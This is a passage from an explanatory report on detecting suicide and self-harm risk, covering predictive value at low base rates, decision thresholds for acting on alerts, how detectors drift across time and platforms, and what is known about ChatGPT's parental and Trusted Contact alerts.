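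The AUC and the base rate aren't enough to calculate the PPV, because the AUC averages over every possible cutoff and an alert uses only one. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100% has an AUC of 0.80, and so does one with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%. At a base rate of 1%, the first has a PPV of 100% and the second 2.5%.

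Real models show a milder version of this. Spittal and colleagues pooled results for models that predict self-harm and for models that predict either self-harm or suicide. Both sets had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of cases. The PPV was 17% for the self-harm models and 9% for the others, because the self-harm models had both a higher base rate (2.1% against 1.6%) and higher specificity (95% against 93%).

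### What happened with suicide prediction models

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in models based on medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for suicide deaths most had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1% or less. The team also simulated such models using population-wide suicide rates and found very low PPVs under a variety of assumptions. They concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event was "near 0".

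A PPV this low is almost unavoidable for suicide deaths in the general population because they are so rare. About 15 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a model that caught every death and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would have a PPV of about 1.5%. "Near 0" understates the PPV for attempts, though. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) cites models with PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts, and one that could exceed 10% with a stricter cutoff that catches fewer cases.

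Six years after Belsher's review, Spittal and colleagues found pooled PPVs of 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm. The 6% assumes a base rate of 0.7%, the average across cohorts that included some very high-risk groups, so it isn't evidence that models had improved. In three large American studies in the same review, which covered outpatients and emergency patients, the PPV for suicide within 90 days was 0.3%.

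The review also includes much higher PPVs from studies that selected samples with a large share of cases. In one, 47% of the children were cases and the PPV was 90%. At a base rate of 2.1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18%.

Spittal and colleagues calculate the PPV of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, in different groups. The PPV would be 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, 5% for suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital and 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm. It would be 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment, where the base rate is 16%.

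These figures assume that a model distinguishes cases equally well in every group, which is doubtful. In a high-risk group, most people have the risk factors that set cases apart in the general population. Two studies in the review predicted suicide among people who had already attempted suicide or come to an emergency department after self-harm, and the models' likelihood ratios were only 1.8 and 4.1. In the first study, the model's alerts were right 14% of the time, compared with 8% if everyone had been flagged.

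### Projections for chat messages

Nelson and colleagues, who tested Verily's crisis filter on simulated messages, projected its PPV at several base rates. They did the same for OpenAI's general safety filter, using the error rates from each of their two test datasets:

| Share of messages that express a crisis | Verily filter, Verily data | Verily filter, NVIDIA data | OpenAI filter, Verily data | OpenAI filter, NVIDIA data |
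|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 27% | 96% | 32% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% | 90% | 15% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% | 81% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% | 68% | 4% |

The projected PPV depends far more on the test messages than on the filter. At a base rate of 1%, NVIDIA's harder non-crisis messages lower the projected PPV of Verily's filter from 56% to 7%. OpenAI's filter has the higher PPV on Verily's data, but it missed 58% of the crises. Its projection also depends on a single false alarm among 900 messages, so the interval at a 1% base rate runs from 53% to 98%.

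The lowest base rate in the projections is 0.5%, which may be too high for a general chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the PPV of Verily's filter would be about 6% using the error rates from Verily's data and 0.3% using those from NVIDIA's data. The base rate would be somewhat higher because the filter also flags other crises, such as abuse and psychosis. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to work without human review.

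### Does a low PPV rule out acting?

Spittal and colleagues argue that it does, at least for screening and for deciding who gets treatment. Most of the people flagged would receive an intensive service they may not need, while more than half of those who go on to harm themselves or die would have been classified as low risk. They also find that the models fully meet only one of 12 standard criteria for a medical screening program, which is that researchers understand how common the condition is and whom it affects. They worry that a low score could falsely reassure staff, and would instead offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare.

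Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, responded to earlier critics by arguing that a PPV is meaningful only in relation to the decision it informs. Each PPV applies to one cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on what will happen to the people above it. They argue that a low PPV may not be a problem if the response does no harm and has other benefits, and that models may be more useful in groups where suicide or self-harm is more common. They favor giving clinicians a calibrated probability instead of a label of high or low risk. Fazel has a stake in the argument as a developer of OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm.

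Ross and colleagues quantified the defenders' case by simulating American primary care patients and estimating how accurate a model must be for its alerts to justify the cost of a response. They set the limit at $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. Safety planning with follow-up calls, which costs $96 and reduces suicide attempts by 17%, needed a PPV of only 0.8% for attempts within a year. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs $1,088 and reduces attempts by 53%, needed 1.7%. Both thresholds fall within the range of yearly stroke risk, 0.6% to 2%, at which American guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients.

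The result depends heavily on the price limit. With a limit of $50,000 and a specificity of 95%, a model would have to catch at least 57% of attempts to justify the calls. None of the three existing models that Ross and colleagues use for comparison catches more than 48%. The researchers' estimates of how well the responses work come mostly from people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after an attempt. A person who gets an unexpected call because of a computer's score may react differently, and the researchers had no primary care data on harms such as stigma.

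Critics are right that these models miss most cases, but this objection is weaker than it seems. People whom a model misses are no worse off than without it, unless a low score reassures their doctor or the alerts take resources away from them. Both could happen in a hospital, and staff there can assess every patient after self-harm, so the critics' alternative of assessing everyone is convincing in that setting. It is much less practical for a chatbot, since no company could arrange clinical assessments for hundreds of millions of users.

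The defenders' argument also leaves open whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that a model is useful only if it leads to an effective response, and that they know of no study that has tested whether using any such model improves outcomes. Simulations can show how accurate a model would need to be if the response works, but not whether the response works for the people the model flags.

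### When to act on an uncertain alert

A rule from medical decision theory makes the disagreement easier to locate. It goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the benefit of acting when a person is in crisis, compared with doing nothing, and H the harm of acting when the person is not. If the probability of a crisis is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

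p > H / (H + B)

A threshold of 5% therefore implies that failing to help someone in crisis is 19 times as bad as acting unnecessarily. For an alert, p is the PPV, or preferably the person's calibrated probability of crisis.

The next table applies the rule to three responses and to the PPVs of 55%, 15% and 1.2% from the first table. The ratios of benefit to harm are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works, since nobody has measured them.

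| Response | Assumed benefit for each unit of harm | Threshold | PPV 55% | PPV 15% | PPV 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Tell a parent | 9 | 10% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Send police | 1 | 50% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |

Reading a helpline number takes a moment of the user's attention, so showing one can be justified even if nearly every alert is wrong. With a threshold of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.15%, the rule would justify showing the number to everyone, without a detector. But the threshold can be low only if the number helps some people. If it helped nobody, B would be zero and even a slight annoyance would outweigh it.

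The balance of benefits and harms is less certain when the alert goes to a parent. A supportive parent may be able to help at once, but a hostile one may have contributed to the crisis, and a teenager who learns that the software reports to parents may stop confiding in it. The threshold for telling a parent could therefore be well below 10% in one family and close to 100% in another. A single cutoff for all users ignores this difference. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly argue that a patient's social support should influence the threshold for a referral.

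The table makes sending police look more defensible than it is, because the rule has to use the probability of the event that the response can prevent. A police visit is meant to stop an imminent attempt, but the 55% is the probability that a conversation contains suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If one in 50 of the correctly flagged users were in immediate danger, the relevant probability would be about 1%, far below the 50% threshold. A police visit could harm the others even though the detector had classified their conversations correctly.

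Djulbegovic and colleagues add a version for responses meant to prevent the predicted event. Acting is then worthwhile if the risk of the event exceeds the harm of the response divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Suppose the follow-up calls in Ross's simulation do each recipient a thousandth as much harm as a suicide attempt. The calls prevent 17% of attempts, so the threshold is 0.001 / 0.17, or about 0.6%. If they prevented only 1.7%, the threshold would be ten times as high. Uncertainty about whether a response works can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the detector.

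Pauker and Kassirer also considered the option of finding out more before deciding whether to act, and derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further tests. Between them, the doctor should test first. For an alert with a PPV of 15%, the equivalent of a test could be a direct question from the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, or a review of the conversation by a trained person before anyone calls a parent or the police. A question is easy to ask, but the user may not answer truthfully, and a review takes time that someone in immediate danger may not have.

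## How do detectors lose accuracy as people and platforms change?

A detector's positive predictive value (PPV) holds only as long as its sensitivity, specificity and the base rate stay the same. All three can shift after testing ends, because people change what they do and companies change what they record. Researchers use the term "drift" for changes over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that make a fixed detector less accurate. There is no official weekly count of individual crises like the one that revealed Google Flu Trends' errors, so most of the evidence on drift comes from tests on old data.

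### Four kinds of change

A detector relies on the relationship between a trace, x, and an outcome, y. Their joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of every combination of the two. There are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common a trace is, and P(y) is the base rate of crises. P(y | x) is the chance of a crisis given the trace, and P(x | y) is how common the trace is among people in crisis or among people who are not.

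How often a trace appears can change even if it still implies the same risk. In *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), students' daily step counts were nearly half as high after the first pandemic lockdown as in earlier years. A model trained on data from the earlier students would have had few such inactive days to learn from.

The base rate of suicidal thoughts can change too. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) cites a June 2020 American survey in which 10.7% of respondents reported suicidal thoughts in the past 30 days, about twice the expected rate. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, a larger share of the people it flagged that month would have been true cases, but risk estimates based on the earlier rate would have been too low.

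When the meaning of a trace changes, which is often called concept shift, the trace becomes a stronger or weaker sign of crisis. In 2019, social media users mostly used "panic" to describe fear and "isolated" to describe feeling detached, but in 2020 they mostly used these words to write about panic buying and quarantine.

Finally, the recorded data can change even when the behavior does not. The GLOBEM students wore two different Fitbit models between 2018 and 2021, according to *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026). Two devices may count different numbers of steps on the same walk.

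These changes often happen together, and a detector's operator sees only their combined effect. During a lockdown, for example, people walk less, a low step count becomes a weaker sign of withdrawal, and depression may become more common.

### How a television series can spoil a search term

Suppose that 0.1% of people are in crisis in a given week. Of these, 20% make a certain search, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. Then a television series about suicide makes viewers curious, and 2% of people who are not in crisis make the same search. The table shows the result for a million people, along with two other changes that could happen instead:

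| | Before | Series airs | Crises double | Half of the searchers in crisis stop searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers in crisis | 200 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Other searchers | 1,998 | 19,980 | 1,996 | 1,998 |
| All searchers | 2,198 | 20,180 | 2,396 | 2,098 |
| Share of searchers in crisis | 9.1% | 1.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The series reduces the share of searchers who are in crisis from about 9% to 1%, although people in crisis behave as they did before. Sensitivity stays at 20%, specificity falls only from 99.8% to 98%, and the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.59. A developer who checked only the AUC would hardly notice that the alerts had become nine times less likely to be right.

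Something similar happened on social media in August 2019, when use of the word "suicide" jumped. Harrigian and Dredze attribute this to the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Lasting changes are harder to correct for than temporary surges like this one, because the old relationship between behavior and mental health never returns.

### Tests on other platforms

Moving a detector to another platform exposes the same weakness as drift over time, and is easier to test. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression on one platform and applied them to others. They found a "substantial loss" of accuracy and several confounding factors in the datasets that can make a classifier look better than it is.

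In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained language models on 35,556 posts labeled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The average AUC was 0.98 on other posts from the same collection, but 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit comments and 0.60 to 0.61 on tweets. These figures exclude a fourth model, whose earlier training had included the Reddit data. Two of the models were 83 percentage points less sensitive to depression on Reddit than on the original collection.

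The drop probably overstates the effect of the platform, because the labels changed as well. The Reddit comments and tweets came with emotion tags, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, so that sadness counted as depression and anger as stress. A model that correctly classified a sad comment about a football match as normal would have been scored as wrong. The drop was about as large when they grouped the conditions differently, which they take as evidence that the labels did not cause it, but every grouping still relied on the emotion tags. The texts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the training collection.

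Making a model base its predictions on symptoms of depression can help it transfer to new datasets. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes models restricted to the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. On Reddit datasets that researchers had assembled in different ways, these models usually matched or beat a language model without that restriction. An unrestricted model can rely on quirks of its training data that other datasets may not share.

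### Tests on later posts

In the study of word meanings, Harrigian and Dredze trained depression classifiers on older posts and tested them on posts from later years. They also measured how stable each word's meaning was by finding the words used in the most similar contexts in each period and calculating what share of these neighbors stayed the same. Scores could range from 0 (no neighbors kept) to 1 (all neighbors kept).

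The next table shows F1 scores for classifiers trained on tweets from 2012–13:

| Words available to the classifier | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words frequent in the training period | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only words also frequent in the test period | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Only words with the most stable meanings | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The ordinary classifier lost accuracy within two years. Dropping words that had become rare restored most of the lost accuracy, so much of the loss came from vocabulary that had gone out of use. The last row slightly overstates accuracy, because the researchers report the vocabulary size that worked best. On Reddit, by contrast, a classifier trained on posts from 2013–14 scored 0.80 both the next year and in 2017–18. Harrigian and Dredze suggest that Twitter conversations follow the news, while Reddit users gather around interests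 that change more slowly.

Classifiers with different vocabularies had almost the same accuracy on past data but gave conflicting results on newer posts. The researchers applied their classifiers to tens of thousands of Twitter and Reddit users to estimate how depression had changed between spring 2019 and spring 2020. Some estimates showed a rise and others a fall. For one training set, the highest and lowest estimates were nearly 10 percentage points apart.

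Without ground truth from the later period, nobody can tell which estimate is right. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* has the same problem. It reports that average risk scores in several Reddit forums rose moderately in the first half of 2025. The researchers suggest that depressive language may have intensified, but the scores could also have risen because users began to write differently about the same feelings.

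Labels can also go out of date. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, returned to Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis before 2015 and collected their posts up to 2021. For each person and period, an annotator read up to 30 tweets, the ones that had most raised a classifier's estimate of depression. The annotator found at least some evidence of depression in 164 of 215 people (76%) from 2012 to 2015, 49 of 107 (46%) from 2015 to 2018 and 31 of 79 (39%) from 2018 to 2021. Other annotators agreed only moderately with these judgments, but the decline is large and fits an illness that comes and goes.

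Yet the old classifier, trained on posts from 2012 to 2015, did about as well on posts from 2018 to 2021 as a classifier trained on the later posts (AUC 0.69 versus 0.68). This is probably because the newer classifier learned from labels that were often no longer true. Collecting new posts without new diagnoses may therefore not help.

The original classifier may also have relied on things other than depression. The depression group contained unusually many fan accounts for celebrities such as Demi Lovato, and the comparison group contained unusually many daily horoscopes. Harrigian and Dredze filtered out many such tweets before testing. A classifier that learned to recognize fans would lose accuracy as they moved on to other celebrities, even if their mental health didn't change.

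### Tests on later years of phone data

Sensor data might seem safer than language, since a step is a step in any year. GLOBEM is the most thorough test of that idea. Xu and colleagues collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students at one American university over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some took part in several years. The team then tested 18 algorithms on whether a student currently reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, which 40% to 47% of the answers did. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which 0.50 is guessing:

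| Test | Algorithm with the best single-year score | Best score by any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, last fifth of the same year's data | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A year left out of the training data | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trained before the lockdown and tested after, or the reverse | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Same students in a different year | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The algorithm that did best within a year was no better than guessing in any other test. The pandemic can't fully explain this, because accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers left out one year, even though the other three always included data from both before and after the lockdown.

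The last row bears most directly on personal baselines because the models were tested on the same students they had been trained on. A year later, what the models had learned was almost useless, and unfamiliar students can't explain the drop. The students' routines, phones, wristbands or symptoms may have changed, but the test can't separate these causes. A personal baseline seems to need updating within a year.

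Xu and colleagues also showed how much the four years differed by training a simple model to identify which year a day of a student's data came from. When trained on one student per year, the model was right 62% of the time for other students, compared with 25% for guessing. When trained on 100 students, it was right 91% of the time. Shorter sleep and more frequent phone unlocking at night were among the behaviors linked to depression in all four years, but the strongest of these correlations were only slightly above 0.1.

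*OAK-Mind* (2026) still lists generalization among the open challenges for phone sensing. *PULSE* (2026) cites a study in which mood models transferred poorly between countries but worked much better when researchers personalized them within a country. This result favors personalized models but doesn't show how long they stay accurate.

### Why hospital models seem to age more slowly

Suicide models based on medical records offer a useful comparison because hospitals have decades of data with known outcomes. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, used records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, to predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit. They trained models on data up to a given year and tested them on later patients. To measure aging, they calculated what share of a new model's advantage over guessing an older model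 had lost:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

A standard model trained on all earlier years lost 5% of its advantage over chance after two years and 12% after eight. Its average AUC when new was 0.80, so a 12% loss would reduce it to about 0.76. Models trained on a single year of data lost more than 17% after eight years. Single-year models lost 11.5% after two years when the researchers applied them to patients at Duke University's hospitals.

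Part of the loss came from American hospitals switching to a new system of diagnosis codes in late 2015, so the same injury or illness could appear in the data under a different code. On patients from 2020, a standard model had an AUC of 0.89 when trained on data up to 2019 and 0.82 when trained on data up to 2015.

Even so, the hospital models lost accuracy much more slowly than those in GLOBEM. They relied on factors such as earlier self-injury, alcohol problems and recorded suicidal thoughts, which probably keep their meaning longer than a slang word or a step count. They also predict risk over a year, which depends less on passing habits. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) supports this. A model built on civilians worked about as well for 260,583 members of the US Navy as a version retrained on Navy data, and adding Navy-specific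 factors helped very little.

But most of these comparisons measure how well a model ranks people by risk. Xiong and colleagues report only AUCs, and they sampled 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, so their study can't show whether predicted percentages stayed accurate (calibration). *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* warns that a score's calibration can fail while its AUC barely changes. In *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, a model tested on new patients was badly calibrated at first, and its calibration improved after it was recalibrated. An alert with a fixed cutoff can therefore start flagging too many or too few people even though the model still ranks them well.

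### How users change their traces

Users of moderated platforms learn which words lead to removal or a warning, and some replace them with substitutes. A detector trained on the old words misses the people who know the platform best but still catches newcomers who write plainly. Adding the substitutes to a word list helps only for a while, because users can change them again. It also raises false alarms, since many of the substitutes are ordinary words.

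Few studies have directly measured this for self-harm. The closest evidence concerns hate speech, where users also coin new terms. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, most became worse at recognizing hateful posts and better at recognizing harmless ones. The researchers argue that the models rely too much on older word associations and miss newer ones. Extra training on examples written to fool a detector did not make the models perform more consistently over time. Coded terms for self-harm might be even harder to detect, since a small group can share one that rarely appears in training data.

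People who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians may also hide them from a phone or chatbot once they know that software is monitoring them, which would leave no trace to detect. The last column of the table of searchers shows how hard this would be to notice. If half of the people in crisis who used to search stopped, sensitivity would fall from 20% to 10%, but the total number of searchers would fall by less than 5%. People who aren't in crisis would still trigger false alarms.

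People also move to new technology for reasons unrelated to detection. Someone who once typed questions about their mood into a search engine may now ask a chatbot. A detector based on searches would miss that person's most informative queries, and one that looks for unusual weeks might flag the switch itself. Such moves could add to the gradual changes that may have inflated the search-log detector's AUC. They also make years harder to compare, because a fall in searches expressing worry could mean that fewer people are worried or only that they are asking elsewhere.

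### How companies change the record

Phone sensing depends on permissions that owners can withdraw and phone makers can redesign. In GLOBEM, 14.5% of location values were missing on average, and Xu and colleagues name withdrawn permission, flat batteries and failed transfers among the causes. When an algorithm needed a complete record, they filled gaps with a median value. This common method makes a missing day look ordinary. If an update prompted many owners to switch off location sharing, it could lead a detector that fills gaps this way to classify their routines as more stable.

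Companies can also close off the data that outsiders need to check for drift. For their study of word meanings, Harrigian and Dredze used a free stream of 1% of all tweets and a public archive of Reddit comments. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Reddit cut most researchers off from the archive that year. Independent teams can still study old posts, but they can't easily find out whether a classifier built on them works today.

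Chatbots add a cause of drift that searches and sensors mostly lack. The chatbot writes half of the record, so when a company updates it, the update can change what users say. Suppose an update makes a chatbot ask directly about suicidal thoughts whenever a user sounds hopeless. More users will mention such thoughts, and a detector will raise more alerts, although no more users are suicidal than before. If another update makes the chatbot give a crisis number and change the subject, users may say less and alerts may fall, although the same share of users is suicidal.

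The detector may change too. Some systems use a general language model, often made by another company, to analyze conversations. When the maker retires a version of the model, its replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. If a company updates its chatbot and detector in the same week, it cannot tell which caused a jump in alerts unless it runs the old detector on the new conversations and the new detector on the old ones.

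### When alerts change the evidence

The more crises people prevent by acting on a detector's alerts, the less accurate the detector appears, because each prevented crisis looks like a false alarm. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 would have a crisis if nobody intervened, and misses another 300 who will have one. Its PPV is 20% and its sensitivity is 40%. If help prevents half of the crises among the flagged people, the records will show 100 crises in that group and 300 outside it, so the PPV will appear to be 10% and the sensitivity 25%.

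Retraining on those records would turn the apparent error into a real one. The new model would estimate the risk for people like the 200 at half its true level and give them lower scores. Some would fall below the cutoff and receive no help, and their crises would return. Recording who received help allows only a rough correction, because staff probably give the most help to the people they worry about most. Withholding help from a random share of flagged people would show their risk without help, but it would be very hard to defend when the risk is suicide.

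Another feedback loop arises when operators check only the people they flag. Suppose 100 users are in crisis, 60 of whom write plainly and 40 in coded language, and a detector flags only the 60. Reviewers confirm those cases, and the records count the other 40 users as safe. A new model trained on those records could find the same 60 and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is still 60%. Its training data would also include 40 examples of coded language labeled as safe, so each round of retraining would make it more likely to miss users who write that way. The audit of Ash avoided this problem because a separate model also checked the conversations that the message classifier had not flagged.

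### Remedies and the outcomes they need

Recalibration is the simplest repair. The operator compares predicted risks with actual outcomes and adjusts the percentages without changing the ranking. In Pall and Yadav's test, it reduced the average calibration error on Reddit and Twitter from 0.36 to 0.04 but changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on average. In the television example, recalibration would correctly lower the search term's stated risk from 9% to 1%. This would stop unjustified alerts, but the search would still be a much weaker signal than before.

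*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023 that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and updated them whenever monitoring showed that their calibration had slipped. The readmission model needed six recalibrations, which left its calibration and accuracy about as good as at the start or better. Updates kept the other two models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. Hospitals usually learn the results of surgery within weeks, but suicide is a much rarer outcome. An operator needs roughly 100 suicides to measure the true risk to within about 20% either way, and at the American suicide rate that would mean following almost 670,000 people for a year.

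Retraining can also restore ranking accuracy if current labels exist. When Pall and Yadav trained their models further on 286 tweets or 625 Reddit comments, the AUC rose by an average of 0.22. Some of that gain may come from learning the new emotion-based labels rather than adapting to the new platform. Such labels are also quick to produce because annotators only have to read the text, while a few hundred verified crises would take far longer to collect.

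Xiong and colleagues tried to build a model that would need less repair. Their method fits a separate model to each past year and considers mixtures of these models that still work reasonably well on current patients. It then chooses the model that would do best if the future matched the least favorable of those mixtures. After two years, this model had lost 2.6% of its advantage over guessing, about half the standard model's loss. After eight years, it had lost 7.7%, about two thirds of the standard model's loss. The method assumes that the future will resemble some blend of the past, and the researchers acknowledge that an event such as a new pandemic would require a different approach.

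Random audits of unflagged cases are the most direct way to find blind spots, but they take a lot of reviewer time because missed crises are rare. If one in 2,000 unflagged conversations contains a risk that the detector missed, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 to find 20. At five minutes each, that is about 83 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers could find more cases per hour by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the cutoff, but conversations containing coded language that the detector misinterprets may get the lowest scores. Reviewers who read only the text also can't identify someone who has stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts.

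Monitoring the inputs takes less work because it requires no data on outcomes. Software can count how often each trace appears, or how many of a word's neighbors have changed, and warn the operator about sudden shifts. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) proposes measures of this kind for models that judge whether a post is positive or negative. The accuracy of these models fell by as much as 23.4% on posts about COVID-19. But the researchers needed correct labels for the posts to show that their measures were useful.

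The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. In the table of searchers, the television series multiplies the number of searches by nine, which any monitor would catch. Searches rise by only 9% when real crises double, and fall by less than 5% when half of the searchers in crisis stop searching. Ordinary weekly variation could hide either of these changes.

A retirement rule states in advance when an operator must switch a detector off or stop acting on its alerts. It guards against the complacency that led Google to stop updating its flu model because it still seemed to work. An operator needs current outcomes to apply a rule based on accuracy, such as a minimum PPV, but not to apply a time limit. Someone has to choose that limit, though, and the evidence supports very different choices. The hospital models kept most of their ranking ability for eight years, whereas the phone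 models had lost almost all of theirs when tested on another year. A company could also suspend alerts after each major update until it had retested them, although people in crisis would go without them in the meantime.

Confirmed outcomes can take years to arrive. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested a Swedish model on English patients who came to hospital after self-harm between 2000 and 2018. They followed these patients until the end of 2019 and published in September 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a model based on medical history, but a chatbot could go through many versions in the same time.

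A much faster method would be to ask a random sample of users about suicidal thoughts every few weeks, whether or not the detector had flagged them. This would give an operator some current cases for recalibration and identify some of the people the detector misses. But it would measure thoughts rather than attempts, and people who have learned to hide from the software may deny having suicidal thoughts, as they do to their doctors.

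## Do the alert systems in use find people in crisis, and do the alerts help them?

Several companies run systems that can alert another person when a user may be in danger. ChatGPT can notify a parent or a friend, Instagram can notify a parent, and monitoring software on school accounts can notify school staff. To judge these systems, researchers would need to know whether alerts reach the right people in time and whether flagged users do better than they would have without an alert. The operators have published little on either question, so most of the evidence comes from outside tests, public records and trials of similar responses in health care.

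### How a ChatGPT conversation becomes an alert

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the first of ChatGPT's alerts in September. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI said it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but preferred this to staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

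Only families that have linked their accounts can receive these alerts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent or teenager can send the invitation, and either can end the link at any time, but the parent is told if the teenager ends it. The alerts now also cover disordered eating and accounts that OpenAI has deactivated over conversations about violence. An alert gives the type of concern and may list sources of support, but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

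OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate feature for adults. A user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a message, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. The message explains only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so.

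Warning the user before alerting the friend gives the user a chance to talk to the friend themselves. It also gives a user who wants to hide a crisis a reason to remove that friend as a contact, which the settings allow at any time.

Human review should reduce false alarms, but each step needed to alert parents can also miss real crises. Suppose 20% of teenagers have linked accounts, the software flags 80% of the crises those teenagers mention to ChatGPT, and reviewers approve 80% of those flags. Parents would then hear about only 13% of the crises that teenagers mention to it, and they wouldn't hear about any that teenagers don't mention.

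### Which accuracy figures OpenAI has published

OpenAI's announcements of the parental alerts and Trusted Contact don't include the systems' sensitivity, positive predictive value (PPV) or number of alerts sent. Its estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis don't measure how many of those signs lead to a correct alert.

*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, covers the company's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026. The story gives no figures on the accuracy of alerts. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This last figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because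 many of those chats might have ended that soon anyway.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed several other unknowns in August 2026, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one when it should have. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

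OpenAI could answer some of these questions without knowing which users later attempted suicide. It has records of how many accounts are linked, how many flags its reviewers reject and how long each alert takes. It could also estimate missed cases with an audit like the one done on Ash.

### A test with scripted teenagers

Without such data, the Youth AI Safety Institute ran its own test. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, assesses the chatbot before and after OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers whose crises involved suicide in one case, self-harm in another and eating disorders in the other two. Conversations for each persona lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of them. No parent account received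 an alert, although every conversation included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges.

The institute did receive four alerts during its wider testing of how ChatGPT responds to mental health prompts. They came from two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, from which testers had sent hundreds of prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

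| | New accounts | Long-used account, before launch | Long-used account, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | More than a dozen | 1 | 1 |
| Subscription | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Prompts | Conversations of up to an hour | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
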